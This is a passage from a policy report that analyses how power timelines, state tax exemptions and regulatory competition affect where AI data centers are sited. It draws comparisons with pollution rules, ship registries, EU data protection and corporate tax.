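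A location that ranks lower won't necessarily lose the data center either. One Wall Street analyst said that "power rules everything right now." A developer that wants every site it can find power for would probably still build at a site that a safety rule had made 1% less valuable, because it isn't choosing between Texas and Finland.

### How far to trust the ranking

The model relies mostly on public data, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say its trends are more useful than any single number. They have moderate to high confidence in their timeline for the United States, and moderate to low confidence in the other timelines. For the United States, they started from Epoch AI's records of about twenty sites, which averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months on the grid. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because grid queues are growing and because the records may overrepresent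 unusually fast projects. Their timeline for India's grid relies mainly on two projects by one company.

Even less evidence supports the UAE's timeline. It comes largely from Epoch AI's projection that the first phase of Stargate UAE will be complete in January 2028. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, compared the costs of a 100 MW site in the UAE and in the United States and found them similar overall. GovAI called its estimates provisional, partly because nobody had yet built a data center of that size in the UAE.

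The model ranks the UAE first, but most AI computing is in the United States. One reason for the difference is that the model largely omits legal and political risk. Its discount rate reflects what large technology companies pay for capital, and its baseline has no allowance for war, a refused chip license or a change in the law. A risk of about one in thirty that such an event would destroy the site's whole value is enough to cancel the UAE's lead. The model also estimates the value of only one additional 100 MW site, and a country where one site is profitable may not have enough electricity for fifty of them.

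The assumption that revenue is the same everywhere matters more. A 5% rise in revenue increases a site's value by about 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's lead. Cloud prices for an older generation of chips were within a 10% band in most of the ten countries but 23% higher in South Korea. Differences of this size could reorder the whole ranking for sites that serve users. The assumption is more reasonable for training sites, because the developer gets the same model wherever it trains.

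Another weakness is that the largest site now draws about ten times as much power as the one in the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that this makes little difference to the financial results, because most costs rise in line with computing capacity. However, a country that can connect 100 MW in two years may need much longer for a gigawatt, and on-site gas is harder to use at that size. The ranking could therefore be different for frontier sites, even if the cost of each month's delay rises in proportion to capacity.

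The model also uses a single timeline for the whole United States, which assumes a state where building is easy, such as Texas. Developers may wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, compared with one to three years in the country generally. These differences are larger than the gap between the United States and Germany in the model. The model therefore estimates how much a month of delay costs, but not how much longer building takes in one state than in another.

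Finally, the model's timelines start too late to capture much of what local governments do. They exclude site selection and early permitting and planning, which are hard to measure and often handled by specialist firms that sell ready sites. A county that takes a year to decide whether to allow a data center would look as fast in the model as one that takes a month.

### Other models and surveys

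McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* finds that electricity is the largest source of cost differences between locations, which at first seems to contradict the Carnegie results. McKinsey modeled a 100 MW AI data center in China's main eastern markets, Northern Virginia, Singapore, northern Sweden and London. It calculated the lifetime cost of building and running each site, divided by the energy the site uses. This cost is about $200 per megawatt-hour in China and nearly $380 in London, and electricity accounts for almost 60% of the difference.

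Most of the disagreement comes from what each model counts. McKinsey models a landlord whose tenants bring their own servers, so it leaves out the chips that dominate Carnegie's accounts. For a site running constantly at 100 MW, the cost gap between London and China is about $158 million a year, less than one month of the revenue in the Carnegie model. Over twelve years, though, the gap adds up to about $1.3 billion in today's money before tax, more than the loss from an 18-month delay. Like the figures for British electricity, this suggests that large cost differences can matter more than how soon a site opens.

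McKinsey still concludes that better schedules are often worth more than lower costs. It also notes that chip export controls can reverse China's advantage, because less capable chips use more energy for the same amount of computing.

The property industry agrees that speed matters. According to JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook*, access to power is the main criterion in choosing a site, followed by community support, network delay and closeness to customers. JLL adds that construction costs may matter more as projects grow. AI regulation isn't one of the four criteria, but JLL covers data centers in general, and few places have had site-based safety rules that could deter a developer.

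Developers may also have good alternatives outside the ten countries in the Carnegie model. Savills' *Global data centres*, which ranks cities by their potential for development, puts Oslo first, Stockholm third and Helsinki sixth. Neither Norway nor Sweden is in the model. If they are nearly as good for developers as Finland, each Nordic country has less room to impose costs that its neighbors don't.

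### Spreading one training run over several sites

All of these models assume that a data center occupies a single site. A developer that cannot get enough power at one site could train a model across several, if connecting them costs little enough. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) describes an extreme case in which 23 sites in the eastern United States share a 10 GW training run. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated fiber would link them.

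In this design, every site holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of each batch of training data, and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites combine their results before any of them starts the next batch. Processing a batch takes about five seconds. A signal takes about 24 milliseconds to travel around the network, and sending the data takes about 190 more, so the exchange adds less than 5% to each step. At worst, a 100-day run would take 105 days, but it could take less because a site can start sending results before it finishes computing.

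The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to construct the data centers. The chips would cost another $150 billion.

The slower training could cost more than the network. At Carnegie's opening rental price, 10 GW of computing earns nearly $20 billion a month, so losing five days would cost about $3.3 billion. By a similarly rough estimate, each month of waiting for 10 GW of power costs between $4.5 billion and $5.9 billion. For a single run, spreading the work would therefore pay if it brought the full capacity into use about a month sooner. But if the sites lost 5% of their output throughout their lives, they would lose about 8.5% of their value, roughly the same as from an 18-month delay.

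Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, and to spread training across sites mainly above 10 GW. Using several sites adds links that can fail, complicates the software, and requires permits from several governments. But smaller sites are easier to connect to the grid, since grid operators take over 55 months to process requests above 200 MW. Epoch AI's earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated a likely limit in 2030 of 1 to 5 GW for one campus and 2 to 45 GW for a distributed network.

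Nobody has tested the 10 GW design, and the published measurements come from much smaller systems. Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. *AuroraRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good responses, on a 4-billion-parameter model. Spreading part of the work from one region to four cut its system's output by 13.7% when the system sent only the parameters that had changed. A system that sent the whole model each time lost more than 80% of its output.

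Extra sites can also waste energy. *PowerScale* (2026) describes a threshold beyond which each additional site makes training faster but less energy-efficient, because more data has to travel and more chips wait for the slowest site. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers training on scattered hardware, finds no clear measurements of how this overhead changes as models get larger. It recommends comparing the full dollar cost of training the same model at one site and at many.

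## What US state tax breaks did, and what happened when states withdrew them

US states compete for data centers mainly by waiving the sales tax on the equipment inside them. In 2026, several states began to withdraw these tax breaks. Economists have tried for decades to estimate how often such incentives change where a company builds, and the withdrawals may eventually help answer that question for data centers.

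### How the exemption works

A company that buys a server normally pays sales tax on it, or an equal "use tax" if it buys the server in another state and brings it in. In Virginia the combined state and local rate is 6% to 7%, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). Virginia has exempted large data centers from this tax since 2010. The exemption covers servers, storage, network equipment, cooling systems and backup generators, and tenants who bring their own machines can claim it too.

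If an operator buys $1 billion of servers in a state with a 6% sales tax, the exemption saves it $60 million. If the chips go out of date after four years, the operator buys three such sets of servers over twelve years and saves $180 million, or about $145 million in today's money at a 6% discount rate. If the chips last only three years, it buys four sets and saves $240 million, or $188 million in today's money. Hong (2026), in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*, reports that some AI equipment lasts only three years, and cites a Tax Foundation estimate that a $5 billion data center could easily spend over $1 billion a year on equipment.

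An exemption can therefore cost a state much more than a one-time grant that costs the same in the first year. The state can't know the full cost in advance because it depends on how much equipment the company later buys. JLARC found that most of the economic benefit comes during construction, while the tax savings continue for as long as the operator keeps replacing its machines.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objects to calling the exemption a subsidy. States usually don't tax the machines a factory buys, partly because its products would then be taxed more than once, and the group argues that servers should be treated the same way. JLARC agrees that the exemption fits this principle. This is a good argument about tax design, but it makes little difference to competition between states, because a developer compares what it would pay in each state, whatever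 the exemption is called.

### What states give up

At the end of 2024, JLARC counted 34 states with a sales-tax exemption for data centers and four more with no sales tax. Broadband Breakfast's *States Reconsider Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026) reports a broader count from April 2026, in which the National Conference of State Legislatures found 38 states with tax incentives for data centers. The cost has grown quickly where states publish it:

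| State | Period | Tax revenue given up |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2024 | $555 million |
| Ohio | 2025 | $1.57 billion |
| Virginia | Fiscal year 2023 | $929 million |
| Virginia | 2025 | $1.6 billion |
| Texas | Per year, as of April 2026 | Up to $1 billion |
| Georgia | 2026 (forecast) | At least $2.5 billion |

The 2024 figure for Ohio comes from WOWO's *Ohio lawmakers take another run at ending lucrative data center tax breaks*. *Lame duck data center legislation?* (Henry, 2026) gives the 2025 figure, which is nearly twelve times what Ohio's tax department had expected and covers only the state's share. With local sales tax, the total was about $2 billion, according to *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break by taxing their equipment* (Stein, 2026), written for a group that wants to limit the exemption. The later Virginia figure and the Georgia forecast are from Fitzgerald's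 *Data center tax breaks are on the chopping block in some states*, and the Texas figure is from Broadband Breakfast. The totals don't all include the same local taxes, so they are more useful for showing growth than for ranking states. Hong cites a finding by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that at least 14 states don't disclose what their data center tax breaks cost.

The accounting firm EY compared the total taxes that a data center would pay, after incentives, in 15 states at the end of 2025. Ohio had the lowest effective rate, at 1.2%, and California had the highest, at 16.9%. Ohio stopped granting new exemptions a few months later, so a company arriving now would face a higher rate than the one EY calculated. The Wall Street Journal reported EY's results in an article that the Hindustan Times carried in September 2026.

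Comparing Ohio with California can't show how much the gap affects where data centers are built, because the two states also differ in land and electricity prices. The gap does look large enough to explain why Ohio has so many data centers, and JLARC points out that California's market is small for a state that contains Silicon Valley. But exemptions are now so common that having one gives a state little advantage over most of its rivals.

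### Studies of whether incentives work

The usual measure of an incentive's effect is the "but for" share, the percentage of subsidized companies that would have gone elsewhere without it. Bartik (2018) reviewed 34 estimates from 30 American studies in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*. He concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them, and that many of the studies tend to overestimate the share. If a state gives every project a $60 million exemption, it gives up $240 million in tax for each project the exemption attracts when the share is 25%, and $3 billion when it is 2%.

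Slattery's estimate is much higher. In the auction study described earlier, she found that about half of the companies would have chosen another state without subsidies. She collected about 400 large deals from 2002 to 2017, in which the average company promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years. She knew which state won each company and often which came second. If Alabama and Ohio each beat South Carolina for similar car plants, for example, but Ohio had to pay $40 million more, the difference shows how much less attractive Ohio was to carmakers. Slattery used many such comparisons to estimate where companies would have gone without subsidies.

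That result concerns a nationwide ban, under which states in the Midwest and South would lose most of the companies they had attracted with subsidies, while Texas and Virginia would keep all of theirs or gain more. States paid $40 billion for gains worth $13 billion to them. An agreement to stop offering subsidies would therefore save the states money as a group, but states that depend on subsidies to compete would have good reason to break it.

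Slattery and Zidar compared places that won a competition for a company with the runners-up. They found that winning places gained about 1,500 jobs in the company's industry, but found no strong evidence of wider economic growth. The job gain would be smaller for a data center, since JLARC estimates that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time staff.

The evidence on data centers themselves is weaker. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) judged Virginia's exemption relatively effective. Analysts in Georgia drew on JLARC's work to assume that 90% of data center construction would not have happened without an exemption, but a later model for Georgia put the share at 30%. JLARC's 2024 report gives no percentage and relies largely on interviews. Company representatives told JLARC that the exemption was a key consideration and that without it they would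 build only what was "absolutely necessary" in Virginia.

The Ohio Chamber of Commerce Research Foundation, a business group, expects companies to spend $108.8 billion on data center construction and equipment in the state from 2025 through 2030. Its estimate of what Ohio could lose is more modest. According to *Voters pushed back on data centers* (2026), from the Cincinnati public radio station WVXU, the foundation estimated a loss of $20.4 billion of investment with a 75% tax break and $6.8 billion with a 25% tax break. A larger tax break shouldn't cause a larger loss, so these are probably cuts of 75% and 25%. If so, ending the exemption entirely would drive away $27.2 billion, a quarter of the expected spending. The foundation consulted the data center industry, yet its figures appear to imply that three-quarters of the investment would come without the tax break.

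### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from Slattery's assumption that a winning state pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If that were always true, a state that withdrew its subsidy while its rivals kept theirs would lose every company it had paid to attract. In practice, a state may not know what its rivals have offered or whether the company has already decided to come, so it can easily pay a company that would have come without the subsidy. Kim (2020) used a different auction model, in which the winning state pays its full bid, and found that companies' choices were "relatively unresponsive to incentives".

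The studies also cover different kinds of incentive. Slattery studied large packages that states negotiated with individual companies, often after a contest. Virginia's exemption is open to any data center that meets the thresholds, and about 90% of the industry, measured by capacity, uses it. The state gives the same tax break to companies that were choosing between several states and to those that needed to be near customers in Washington, D.C.

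Data centers might still respond more to tax breaks than the factories and offices in most of Bartik's studies. Most of their investment goes into equipment, so a tax on equipment costs them more than most businesses. Training sites also don't need to be near users, and JLARC suggests that remote counties could compete for them.

But electricity is harder to find than it was when Virginia's exemption began. In the Carnegie model, losing typical state incentives costs a site slightly less than a six-month delay does. A developer would therefore have good reason to choose the state with the tax break if both sites could get power equally soon, but not if it had to wait a year longer there.

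For frontier training sites, 90% therefore looks too high. A quarter to a third is more plausible, but the evidence is limited. Georgia's 30% comes from a single model, and the Ohio foundation may have taken its estimate of a quarter from earlier research such as Bartik's, in which case it doesn't independently confirm that research.

A lower share would also mean that the state gets less back from the exemption. JLARC estimates that Virginia recovers 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar of tax it gives up. If that estimate assumes a share of 90% and the true share is 30%, the return is closer to 16 cents. Much of the remaining money would go to companies that would have built in Virginia anyway.

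### Ohio's freeze

The legislature once tried to end Ohio's tax exemption for data centers through the state budget. Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the change because he thought it would make Ohio less competitive, WOWO reports. In May 2026, after the news outlet Signal Ohio revealed how much the exemption cost, DeWine stopped accepting new applications.

The legislature has not decided what comes next. House Bill 646 would have halved the exemption for new projects, limited local tax breaks and regulated water use, but it died in June. Senate Bill 374, which would end new exemptions from October 2027, had its first hearing in mid-November. The freeze was still in place on November 23, according to WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026).

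The freeze doesn't affect the companies that build the most. Amazon, Meta and Google have state contracts that give them the exemption on any facility they build in Ohio until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058 respectively. If Amazon keeps expanding there, that won't be evidence of how companies behave without the tax break. The freeze's effects will show only in companies that don't already have a contract, including developers that want to build their first site in the state.

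On November 3, voters approved all 21 local ballot questions that would limit or block data centers, by WVXU's count. Henry counts 18 communities, all of which voted for such measures. More than 100 local moratoriums were already in force in September, and a campaign group is collecting signatures to put a statewide ban on large new data centers to a vote in 2027. Governor-elect Amy Acton wants to block new construction unless developers pay their own energy costs and hire union labor, among other conditions.

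If fewer companies choose Ohio in 2027, it will be hard to say whether the tax change or the moratoriums caused it. A moratorium can easily matter more, because it prevents a company from building, whereas a company that loses an exemption can still build if it pays the tax. The two policies may also be negotiated together. George Lang, a Republican state senator, has suggested ending the exemption in exchange for an end to local moratoriums.

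### Reversals in other states

In 2024, New Jersey approved a $500 million tax credit for data centers, with a unanimous vote in the state senate. In August 2026, it canceled the remaining $250 million after a vote of 35 to 4, according to the Hindustan Times. Arizona and Illinois have also paused or ended exemptions, and the newspaper lists Washington among more than ten states where governors or legislators have acted against the tax breaks.

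In Illinois, the number of projects with exemptions grew from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024. Hong notes that the state stopped publishing its yearly revenue loss from the exemptions in fiscal year 2023. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much the change will save.

Washington's tax break for data centers began after Yahoo and Microsoft halted expansions in the center of the state. Officials had ruled around 2008 that neither company qualified for an existing tax deferral. ProPublica's *How a tax break for data centers snowballed*, an investigation with The Seattle Times, reports that the governor then proposed a rebate on replacement servers. Because delay is expensive, the halt is better evidence that taxes mattered to the companies than a threat in an interview would be. But it doesn't show that either would have moved, since both also had reason to pressure the state.

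According to ProPublica, Washington's data center tax break was costing the state more than $117 million a year by 2023, and Microsoft had received over 65% of the savings since 2018. The state legislative auditor's *Data Center Equipment* (JLARC, 2016) had recommended keeping the tax break because data center construction was raising rural property values. This shows that investment followed the tax break, but not that the tax break caused it.

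Virginia's senate proposed that the state's sales tax exemption for data centers end on January 1, 2027, and the dispute left the legislature without a budget at the end of its regular session. Virginia has since kept the exemption and begun to tax the electricity that data centers use. This tax is harder for existing data centers to avoid than a sales tax on servers, because they can't move and need electricity to run, but a company planning a new site can still choose another state.

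More states may follow. In April, Broadband Breakfast reported that lawmakers in 28 states had introduced bills to reduce or change their incentives. By September, legislators in 16 states were considering bans on data center development, according to Henry.

### Whether projects have moved

Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that future projects could go to Indiana, West Virginia or Wyoming, which have kept their tax breaks. Neither that article nor WVXU's reporting from Ohio names a project that has moved. At the end of November, Brad Tietz, a lobbyist for the Data Center Coalition, still spoke of departure as a possibility, saying he hoped that Ohio's new rules would not "send us to other states" (WVXU, *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*, 2026).

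It is too early to conclude that companies will stay. A large site can take almost two years to build, so most of those opening in 2026 were planned under the old rules. Some companies may also be waiting for the opposition to fade. Ian Boccaccio of the tax firm Ryan called it "a passing fad" that would end within two years, and he was advising clients to consider other state tax breaks for investment. A company that takes this advice could recover some of what it lost without moving.

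The reversals also overlap, which makes them less useful as a test of what a state risks by withdrawing its exemption alone. If only Ohio withdrew its exemption, a developer could choose among many states that still offered one. Each additional state that does so leaves the developer with fewer alternatives, so Ohio risks less by not restoring its own. The states are responding to similar complaints about electricity bills, water and lost revenue, and haven't agreed to act together.

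This is evidence against a simple race to the bottom, because governments that feared losing investment are now making data centers pay more or refusing them entirely. But they are responding to costs that fall on local voters and taxpayers. In the economic models, states respond more readily to such costs than to harm that an AI model trained there might cause elsewhere.

### What states ask for in return

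Most programs require a company to invest a minimum amount, and many also require jobs or a minimum payroll:

| Program | Minimum investment | Jobs or pay |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $150 million | 50 jobs at 150% of the local average wage |
| Virginia, distressed areas | $75 million | 10 jobs |
| Virginia, extension to 2040 | $35 billion | 1,000 jobs |
| Virginia, extension to 2050 | $100 billion | 2,500 jobs |
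| Ohio, before the freeze | $100 million | $1.5 million annual payroll |
| Maryland | $2 million | 5 jobs within three years |

These requirements are modest for a frontier site. About 15 employees earning $100,000 each would meet Ohio's payroll requirement. Texas requires an investment of at least $200 million, and New York has no minimum, according to Hong.

Newer proposals would require more, but the requirements still concern the building. Virginia's lower house passed a bill that would limit the exemption to data centers that are highly energy efficient and use diesel generators less. JLARC suggested that the state could also require companies to meet energy and environmental management standards, study the noise a new site would make, and check for effects on historic places. The Ohio village of Perry will hold developers financially responsible for the jobs and tax revenue they promise.

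None of these programs or proposals, including the options JLARC published two years after the release of ChatGPT, requires a developer to test its models, protect model weights or report large training runs. Another state's law could contain such a condition, and a state without one in its tax program can still regulate models through a separate AI safety law.

Because these tax breaks have had no safety requirements, competition over them has not removed any. Competition may have discouraged states from proposing such requirements, but a simpler explanation for their absence is that many of the programs began when data centers mostly ran websites and streaming services, and legislators wanted jobs and investment.

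A state could still use an exemption to obtain safety commitments. Virginia already makes each company sign an agreement with its economic development agency, and JLARC's proposed management standards would require companies to obtain certification. The state could similarly ask for certification of how a site protects model weights. An operator that saves $60 million on each $1 billion of servers would probably accept a $5 million audit. The condition would make Virginia only slightly less attractive than a state that offered the same exemption without it.

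A company can still avoid the condition by giving up the exemption and paying the tax. In Virginia, the data center's owner signs the agreement even when a tenant owns the servers, so a state that wanted test results would also need the tenant's commitment. Virginia's development agency opposes adding other policy goals to an incentive meant to attract investment.

Public reporting would probably also require a change in the law. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) says the agency may publish the jobs a data center creates and a range for its investment, but neither would give the public any information about training runs.

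Existing agreements also limit this approach. Virginia's development agency warns that breaking them could expose the state to lawsuits and make future investors distrust it. Ohio would face a similar problem with Amazon, Meta and Google, whose contracts run for about another thirty years. If Ohio reopened its program, it could ask new applicants for safety commitments, but it would have to renegotiate with those three companies or regulate them through another law.

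## Evidence from other industries where firms choose their regulator

State tax breaks for data centers have carried no AI safety conditions, so they can't show whether competition would weaken such conditions. Manufacturers, shipowners, technology companies and multinational taxpayers have been choosing among governments for much longer. In a race to the bottom, companies move in response to rules, and governments adjust their rules to attract or keep them. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveyed research on labor, the environment, corporate governance and banking, and concluded that both happen only in rare circumstances. More often, local politics produced a variety of rules, rather like those of the towns in Tiebout's model.

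### Whether pollution rules move factories

The best measurements come from the US Clean Air Act. Under its 1970 amendments, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides which areas fail the national standards for each of several pollutants. In an area that fails the standard for a pollutant, factories that emit it face stricter rules. A company making a large investment there has to install state-of-the-art pollution controls, and since 1977 it has also had to offset new emissions with cuts at another source in the same county.

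Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, used 1.75 million records of American factories from 1967 to 1987. He compared the growth of the same factory with and without the stricter rules, and the growth of polluting and clean factories in the same county, so that he wouldn't mistake a local recession for an effect of regulation. Between 1972 and 1987, counties under the stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties (95% confidence interval 118,000 to 1,065,000), equal to 3.4% of American manufacturing employment. His estimates for lost capital and output are too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

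The job loss was measured relative to other counties, so a factory that moves 100 jobs from a strict county to a lenient one adds 200 to the total. If all the measured loss came from such moves, about 295,000 jobs changed counties and the country lost none. Greenstone couldn't tell how many jobs moved within the United States, went abroad or disappeared. He doubted that they had all moved to lenient counties, because steelworks and paper mills are expensive to relocate and a lenient county could become strict later.

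A recent working paper, *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy* (Cropper, Hu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the job losses began later than Greenstone found. Greenstone had to infer each county's early status from pollution monitors, because the EPA classified whole regions until 1978. The working paper uses the official classifications instead. It finds no significant effect on employment in polluting industries from 1969 to 1976, and a relative loss of about 500,000 jobs between 1978 and 1988. The rules for new factories had become stricter by then, but they also covered far fewer places. In 1972, the EPA classified two-thirds of counties as failing the standard for airborne particles, including many that met it but shared a region with a county that didn't. In 1978, when it judged each county separately, it listed only 433. The earlier rules may have had less effect because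 a company has little to gain from moving if most of the alternatives are strict too. The data can't separate this explanation from the stricter rules, but if it is right, an AI safety requirement that covered most good sites would drive away less investment than one that covered a few.

Rules also seem to matter more when the alternatives are close together. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews the research and finds effects that are statistically significant but small compared with general trends in production. One study it covers found that differences between states did not systematically affect where manufacturers built new plants. Within New York State, however, a strict county attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than a lenient one. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that small areas differ less in other respects,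 so regulation has more influence on the choice. Likewise, in the two-state example, a state with a small location advantage can lose the site over a cheap requirement.

Trade data show that regulation can also shift production abroad. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Levinson and Taylor studied about 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. When an industry's pollution-control costs rose by 1%, its net imports rose by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. For the average industry, the change in net imports they attribute to regulation equaled 10% of the growth in trade.

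Levinson and Taylor also explain why earlier studies often found no effect. If an industry's dirtiest factories close and imports replace them, the remaining factories spend less on pollution control on average, so an industry that regulation has hit hard can look lightly regulated. They corrected for this by predicting each industry's costs from where in the United States it was concentrated. According to Dechezleprêtre and Sato, Levinson later argued that the result shows imports rising in industries where the gap between countries' rules is widening, but does not show that higher costs cause the imports.

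Averages across industries can also hide large effects. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) found that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs were the hardest to move, and that these costs had a significant effect on imports in polluting industries that could move easily. A developer choosing its next training site can move easily, because it hasn't built there yet. An average that includes many existing steelworks will understate how readily the developer might go elsewhere.

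On the other hand, AI safety requirements may cost less. American steel, paper and oil-refining plants spent about 1% of revenue to comply with environmental rules in 2005, and the average factory spent 0.4%. The monitoring in the earlier examples, at $10 million a year, would also cost about 0.4% of revenue for a 100 MW site in the Carnegie model, and about 0.04% for a 1 GW site. The pollution studies are therefore a reasonable guide to requirements of that kind, and suggest a small effect. They offer little evidence about the effect of a rule that stops construction for six months.

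Factories that were already operating responded differently from new ones. Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe a study in which factories in strictly regulated counties were less likely to close than those elsewhere but grew more slowly. Greenstone also found slower growth among factories that stayed open. A host government that tightened its rules after a training site opened would probably keep the site, but it could lose the next phase of construction.

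Strict rules don't always have a measurable economic cost. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that Europe's carbon market cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, while its effects on companies were insignificant or positive. But the European Union gave many factories free emission permits, so they had less reason to leave.

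### Whether governments weaken rules in response

If states are racing to the bottom, a state should relax enforcement when its competitors are more lenient but have no reason to tighten it when they are stricter. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States did react to their competitors, but their reactions did not fit this pattern.

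Konisky later reached a different conclusion with Woods in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*. They examined 35 years of enforcement of air and surface-mining rules and found the uneven pattern in both, and it was stronger for mining under Republican presidents. The newer result deserves more weight because it covers a longer period, although less enforcement doesn't by itself show how much more pollution people breathed. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, also found that economic competition between states helped spread laws that forbid state environmental agencies to regulate more strictly than federal law requires.

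There is evidence for both parts of the race, though it is stronger for factories moving than for governments weakening oversight. The governments in these studies were mostly enforcing federal standards that they could not repeal, so any competition had to be through enforcement. A government hosting AI training sites could likewise keep an audit requirement in law but rarely send an auditor. If a state had only a few very large sites, their developers would quickly notice the lax enforcement, but the public might not.

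### Ships, flags and port inspections

A ship is subject mainly to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can change flags by registering it elsewhere. Leaving a regulator is easier in shipping than in any other case in this comparison. Open registries accept foreign owners with few conditions. The ten largest hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to the shipping institute ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Greek owners control 5,124 ships but register only 562 in Greece, the newspaper To Vima reports.

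Countries that receive these ships have responded by inspecting them in port. European and Canadian authorities coordinate their inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner fixes it, and the authorities can ban ships from their ports. The detention rate rose from 4.03% in 2024 to 4.18% in 2025, when the authorities issued 19 bans, according to the Paris MoU (2026).

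The authorities also grade every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years as white, grey or black, based on its inspections and detentions in that period. Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained* lists 40 white flags, 19 grey and ten black. A flag's grade is part of each ship's risk profile, which affects how often inspectors board the ship. An owner who picks a poorly graded flag can therefore expect more time in port. This gives a registry that wants good customers a reason to refuse bad ships.

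Detention rates differ widely between flags. From 2023 to 2025, 44 of 138 inspections of ships registered in Cameroon led to detention, or 32%, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). For Malta, which runs one of the large open registries, it was 101 of 3,637, or under 3%, and the same report puts Malta on the white list. A government can evidently compete for foreign ships without letting them become dangerous. These figures don't prove that inspections are the reason, however, since careful owners may prefer Malta. The Tokyo MoU, the Asian and Pacific counterpart of the Paris MoU, says its inspections have helped eliminate substandard ships and cites a falling casualty rate that tracks detentions (WorldPorts, *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*), but this is the organization's assessment of its own work.

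Port inspection also misses ships that avoid the inspecting ports. WorldPorts' *UNCTAD: The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* describes a surge in "flag-hopping" and the "shadow fleet" as sanctions and regulations have tightened. Governments are working on guidelines for registering ships, partly to stop fraudulent registrations, but the guidelines will not be mandatory, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

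For AI, the nearest equivalent to a port is a market where a developer wants to sell. A regulator there can test a model for dangerous abilities wherever it was trained, just as an inspector can check a ship's fire doors wherever the ship is registered. But testing the finished model won't reveal whether thieves could have copied its weights during training. To check that, the regulator would have to demand records as a condition of sale. It would have no power over a model the developer used only internally.

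### Ireland and data protection

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to companies that serve people in Europe, wherever they are based. Since 2018, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment has led most of its cross-border cases. For Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland. Ireland collects taxes from these companies and many of its residents work for them, but it has about 1% of the EU's population, so nearly all the people its regulator protects from these companies live in other countries.

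The lead regulator sends its draft decision to the other national regulators. If they object and cannot reach agreement with it, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute by vote. This has produced an unusually clear record of what the host would have done alone:

| Case | Irish proposal | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
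| Meta, data transfers to the United States, 2023 | No fine | €1.2 billion |

In another case, the Irish regulator accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to show them personalized advertising. The board rejected the argument, and the case ended in January 2023 with fines of €390 million for Meta. The cases were also slow. The decision on data transfers came almost ten years after the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems first complained about the transfers.

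This record is consistent with a host country being lenient toward companies it wants to keep, but it could also be explained by the Irish regulator's initial budget, which was small relative to the companies it had to supervise, and by the legal reasons it had for its positions. The record also doesn't show that companies chose Ireland for lenient regulation. Google and Facebook set up there years before the GDPR, when low taxes and an English-speaking workforce were already good reasons to do so. Ireland has since imposed about €4 billion in fines, more than any other EU country, though appeals have kept it from collecting most of the money.

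An EU regulation adopted in 2025, which will apply from April 2027, gives regulators 15 months to complete most cross-border investigations, with a possible extension of 12 months. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the European Commission the main responsibility for supervising the largest companies, so the host country no longer leads on their most important duties.

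OpenAI's experience shows how a developer can change its lead regulator without moving any chips. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month. Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. In February 2024, OpenAI's Irish company became the provider for European users, which made Ireland's data protection authority the lead regulator. A training site in Sweden or France would not make that country's authority the lead regulator for OpenAI.

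### Corporate tax and the global minimum

Governments have competed over company taxes more openly than over safety or privacy. Across the countries the OECD tracks, the average corporate tax rate fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in 2024. Tax revenue held up better than the rates, partly because many governments also removed deductions. This decline doesn't measure how readily a physical site would move, because multinationals can often move profits without moving a factory, for example by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country own their patents.

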